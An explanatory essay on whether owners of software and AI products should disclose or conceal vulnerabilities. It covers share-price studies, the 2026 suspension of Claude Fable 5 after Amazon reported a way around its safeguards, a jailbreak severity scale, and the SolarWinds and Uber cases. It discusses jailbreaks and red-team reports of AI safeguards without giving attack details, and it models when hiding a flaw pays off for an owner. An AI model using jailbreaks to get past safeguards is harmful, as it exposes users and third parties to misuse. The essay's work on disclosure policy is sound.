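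If a share typically moves 2% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, a 0.6% fall after a single announcement can't be distinguished from ordinary movement. Averaging over 147 independent announcements would reduce the typical error to 2/√147, or about 0.17%, making a 0.6% fall easy to detect. The announcements were not fully independent, since each vendor had about eight on average, so the true error was probably somewhat larger.

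The same arithmetic makes it hard to tell how long the loss lasts. Over 20 trading days, random movements add up and the typical error grows by a factor of √20, to about 0.74%. That is larger than the 0.6% effect, so a permanent loss would look much like one that disappeared within a week.

Studies of actual breaches have also found losses. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found a smaller fall that grew the next day, then shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

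All three studies are old, and none covers AI. A similar study of AI incidents would be difficult because some of the most important developers have not been publicly traded. Anthropic was still privately owned in June 2026, when it suffered the most disruptive incident of this kind so far. At a company as large as Google or Microsoft, one chatbot flaw affects a tiny part of the business. It is also hard to attribute a single price movement to one cause. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023, after people noticed a factual error in an advertisement for its Bard chatbot, but investors were also reacting to a disappointing launch event and to competition from Microsoft. Bitcoin's fall after the cryptography statement is just as hard to explain.

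### Whether the loss comes from the flaw or from how the owner handles it

An event study of a disclosed flaw usually measures the combined effect of several things investors learn at once: that the product has a weakness, that attackers may now know about it, and how well the vendor has responded. Telang and Wattal found larger losses when the flaw was more severe and when the vendor had no patch ready at the announcement. Smaller vendors and those in competitive markets also lost more, presumably because their customers could more easily switch to another vendor.

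Vendors lose less when a patch is available at disclosure, which suggests that they can avoid some of the loss by repairing the flaw first. This is the main promise of coordinated disclosure. But the flaws that vendors fail to patch in time may be harder to fix or more dangerous in ways that a severity rating does not capture, so some of the extra loss could come from the flaw itself. Studies of announcements also cannot include flaws that stayed secret, so the figures do not measure how much a vendor would have lost by saying nothing.

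The owner's behaviour can attract its own publicity, as Eurostar's accusation of blackmail and Anthropic's dispute with Cathedral both did. Nobody has measured how many customers either company lost as a result. A shop with no listed shares would need a measure other than share price, such as how many customers cancel their accounts in the month after an announcement compared with the same month in other years.

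### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of security partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, it received an export control order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

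The order came after Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The report included only one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later reported that every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its own older models.

Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely to exist. The testing may well have made the model safer, but the model still went offline less than a week after launch.

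Access returned in stages. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

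Anthropic also accepted some lasting burdens. It promised designated government partners early access to its most capable new models, staff to work alongside their testers, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. Requests to Fable 5 that the new classifier blocks now go to the older Opus 4.8, so customers whose harmless programming requests trigger the classifier get a weaker model than the one they chose.

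Customers who had no part in the flaw also lost service. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that the suspension cut off businesses, developers and subscribers in every market. The law firm Steptoe advised organisations not to let anything critical depend on a single model. If the shop's assistant had run on Fable 5, the shop could have moved it to another Anthropic model that evening, but the new model might have responded differently to known attacks. The shop would have had to choose between leaving customers without an assistant over the weekend and letting an untested model handle refunds. A small owner could prepare by testing a second model in advance, or by planning to switch off refunds and answer only simple questions.

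The government learned of the technique from a report sent to it, so keeping the technique secret from the public would not have prevented the suspension order. The order might lead owners to conclude that it is safest to keep such findings from governments too, which would be a bad result for officials who want companies to report flaws.

People still disagree about whether the order was justified. The government feared that hostile users could get past the safeguards on a model with unusual hacking ability, and it had to decide before anyone could study the finding at length. Anthropic replied that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. It supports a legal power to block unsafe models but wants a fair and transparent procedure. Willison (2026) was harsher, arguing that non-technical officials seemed ready to ban any model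 that could help people secure their code. According to a report he quotes, Katie Moussouris, who assessed the findings, said Anthropic was not paying her.

The case is also a weak guide to what other developers should expect, because Anthropic already had a difficult relationship with the administration. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a report that officials had asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If the same jailbreak had been found in the model of a company on better terms with the government, the matter might have been settled informally. Anthropic had a lot to lose from a longer dispute, with a private valuation of $965 billion and plans to sell shares to the public. Neither Anthropic nor Bove gives a figure for the sales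 it lost in those 19 days.

### Severity scores and an open channel

Part of the problem in June was that a company and a government had no shared way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic responded with Cyber Jailbreak Severity, a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the calculated score, for example if the output includes a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

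The capability rating can end the scoring by itself. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they can't already get from other tools, the result is level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a common software component. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell at that time would have scored high because no other tool could find it, but it would be level 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

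By that rule, the finding that led to Fable 5 being taken offline would probably have scored at or near zero, if Anthropic is right that other models could do the same things. A company under pressure has an obvious reason to propose a scale that rates its own incident as minor. But the rule is sensible in itself, and Anthropic drafted the scale with Amazon, whose researchers had found the jailbreak, as well as Microsoft and Google. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the idea spread to the wider industry in November, when the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

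An agreed score could make disclosure less damaging to a developer. The developer could tell customers that someone had found a level 1 jailbreak and that a repair was under way, without releasing the prompts, and a government would have a reason not to treat it like a level 4. But someone still has to check the score, and the capability rating depends on comparing the output with what other models produce. An outside assessor would therefore need the exact prompts, so one more party would hold the record.

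Anthropic announced its open reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks on the day the controls ended. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the channel does not pay finders, and that Anthropic itself has warned that a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels. Anthropic does pay for biological jailbreaks, but that programme is confidential.

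### How internal documents became evidence against SolarWinds

Owners who fear legal trouble often think of SolarWinds. In 2020 attackers, widely believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service, inserted malicious code into an update of the company's Orion software, which gave them potential access to the systems of thousands of customers. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, charged the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, with fraud and internal control failures (SEC, 2023).

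The SEC built much of its case on internal documents that security staff had written. One was a 2018 presentation in which an engineer described the remote access set-up as "not very secure". According to TechTarget, the engineer warned that an attacker could "basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". NYU's *SEC Charges SolarWinds and Its CISO with Fraud and Internal Controls Failures* reports that assessments Brown received showed that in September 2019 the company had a process in place for only 21 of 325 security controls in a NIST catalogue. That number may overstate the problem, because NIST intends companies to choose from the catalogue and adapt it.

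The engineer had found a weakness and explained plainly what could happen, as a good security assessment requires. Five years later the SEC quoted the engineer's words in a complaint that sought financial penalties and a ban on Brown serving as an officer or director of a public company. It was the SEC's first cybersecurity case against an individual security chief, so others in that job had reason to wonder how to phrase future reports.

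*SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) explains that the judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He rejected the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts because he considered those statements too vague to mislead investors. He also rejected the claims about how the company had described the attack, because the company was still investigating at the time. The SEC had argued that poor cybersecurity breached the rules on internal accounting controls, but the judge held that those rules concern financial transactions.

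The claims that survived concerned a statement on SolarWinds' website about its access controls and password policies. The SEC alleged that the company's actual practices were materially different. The internal documents were therefore dangerous mainly in combination with a public claim. If a company writes "our remote access is weak" in a private report and "we strictly control access" on its website, a regulator can compare the two. The shop would run the same risk if it promised on its website that its assistant could never pay a refund to the wrong person while its red team's report described how to make the assistant do so.

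In 2025 the SEC acknowledged in a joint statement of facts that SolarWinds had followed practices its website described, including password rules, vulnerability testing and penetration testing. On 20 November it dropped the remaining claims and gave up the right to bring them again. The company and Brown paid nothing and gave up only possible claims against the government. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says the decision was discretionary and "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case", so the dismissal gives other companies limited reassurance.

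Tannenbaum and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies on such matters, warn that shareholders, customers and other regulators can still sue. Since December 2023, listed companies in America have had to report material cyber incidents promptly and describe how they manage cyber risk, which gives opponents more public statements to compare with private documents. The dismissal may have eased the worry that security teams would stop looking for flaws, but nobody has measured whether they tested less or recorded less during the two-year case.

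### The conviction of Uber's security chief

Uber hid a theft from investigators. *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), a federal appeals court opinion, sets out the facts. In 2014 an intruder found a login key in code that Uber had left public and used it to download drivers' data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, began to investigate. The following year Uber hired Joseph Sullivan as its security chief, and he gave evidence to the FTC about how the company protected data.

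In October 2016 hackers found similar keys in Uber's private code store and downloaded the unencrypted names and driving licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Uber's staff tracked the hackers down and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement that relabelled the intrusion as research under the company's bug bounty. Sullivan helped to draft the agreement. He later approved statements to the FTC that Uber encrypted such data.

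The concealment lasted more than a year. Sullivan falsely told Uber's new chief executive that the hackers had not downloaded any data. When the chief executive learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and announced the breach. The FTC then withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber and prepared a new one with extra reporting duties.

A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means knowing about a serious crime and concealing it. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that he received three years' probation and that the hackers had also taken the personal details of 57 million customers. The appeals court upheld the conviction, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (*Order List*, 2026).

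Sullivan argued that the non-disclosure agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact. The court disagreed, because a company cannot make a completed crime lawful by approving it later. If the shop runs a bug bounty with published rules that allow outsiders to test its refund tool, it can agree with a tester who follows them to keep the details private. But if a stranger steals customers' records and then asks for a reward, the theft is still a crime even if the shop calls the payment a bounty.

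Sullivan concealed an actual theft of data while the FTC was asking about the same weakness, so the ruling does not make it a crime just to keep a vulnerability secret. The court did not settle whether silence alone can count as obstruction when a person has no duty to speak. It held that the jury must also have found that Sullivan caused Uber to break its own duty to inform the FTC, and that this was enough for obstruction.

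### Why an owner might prefer not to know

A written record can help someone prove negligence, which roughly means failing to take reasonable care. One well-known test from American law compares the cost of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, p, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. An owner who leaves the precaution out is careless if:

B < p × L

Suppose the shop could fix its refund tool for £2,000, and without the fix has a 10% chance of losing £50,000 of other people's money. The expected loss is £5,000, so the shop should pay for the fix. A good vulnerability record makes this calculation much easier for the other side in a lawsuit. It describes the impact, suggests a repair that someone can price, and includes the attack's success rate, which gives some indication of the chance of a loss. It is also dated, so a court can see how long the owner knew about the vulnerability.

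Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the fear of creating such evidence, which legal scholars have warned about, may also lead developers to leave jailbreak reports unanswered. As a sign that liability worries the industry, they note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI. Anthropic opposed the bill, and OpenAI backed away from it after public criticism.

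The bill is good evidence that developers care about liability, but weak evidence that some of them ignore reports because of it. SpaceXAI's automatic reply to Barton-Cooper could equally have come from an inbox that nobody had time to read. Telling the two explanations apart would require internal emails, or a comparison of reporting before and after a change in the law.

Staying ignorant of weaknesses also gives an owner little protection, because courts can ask what a careful owner should have known. A company that never tests a public assistant with access to payments may look worse than one that tested and missed something. Ignoring an outsider's report does not remove the record, since the sender has a dated copy. Records can also help the owner. A report from 3 March followed by a repair on 13 March is evidence of reasonable care, and SolarWinds ended up in a stronger position because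 it had carried out the tests it described. The most harmful record shows that a serious weakness was cheap to fix but still open a year later, so owners who do not expect to repair what they find have the strongest incentive to avoid records.

### Comparing disclosure with concealment

The known costs differ greatly in how well anyone has measured them:

| Cost to the owner | When the owner or a finder discloses | When the owner conceals and the truth comes out | Quality of the evidence |
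|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | About 0.6% of share value on the day, for software vendors | Probably more, but unknown | Disclosure: average of 147 announcements, none about AI. Concealment: no measurement |
| Disruption | Fable 5 offline for 19 days | An attack may force a shutdown at a worse moment | One unusual case for disclosure |
| Legal exposure | Internal documents can support a lawsuit, as at SolarWinds | A conviction and stricter regulation, as at Uber | Two American cases, both involving real intrusions |

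An owner who thinks only of itself might compare the options like this. Let D be the cost of disclosing a flaw now, C the cost if the owner hides it and people find out later, and q the chance that they do. Hiding it is cheaper on average if:

q × C < D

As a rough illustration, D could be the 0.6% loss after a vulnerability announcement and C the 2.1% loss after a breach. Hiding the flaw would then pay off if the chance of discovery were below about 29% (0.6/2.1). The two figures come from different companies and years, and the breached companies had not necessarily hidden anything. If a cover-up raised C to 6%, the threshold would fall to 10%.

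An owner who hides a flaw is probably more likely to be found out now than when Telang and Wattal collected their data, because AI models find flaws in public code much faster than people did then. Employees, testers and suppliers also know things that an owner might want to hide, and Uber's concealed data breach became public after the company changed chief executives. The shop's private refund rule is harder for strangers to find, so the shop may still be tempted to say nothing.

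The formula leaves out the people who lose money or privacy while the flaw stays open. As in Arora and colleagues' model, the owner bears only part of those people's losses, so concealment can be cheaper for the owner and still do more harm overall. A shop that repaired the refund tool before anyone misused it might reasonably publish only a short notice. If thieves had already used the tool to send customers' money to their own cards, those customers would need to know, even if the announcement hurt the shop's sales.
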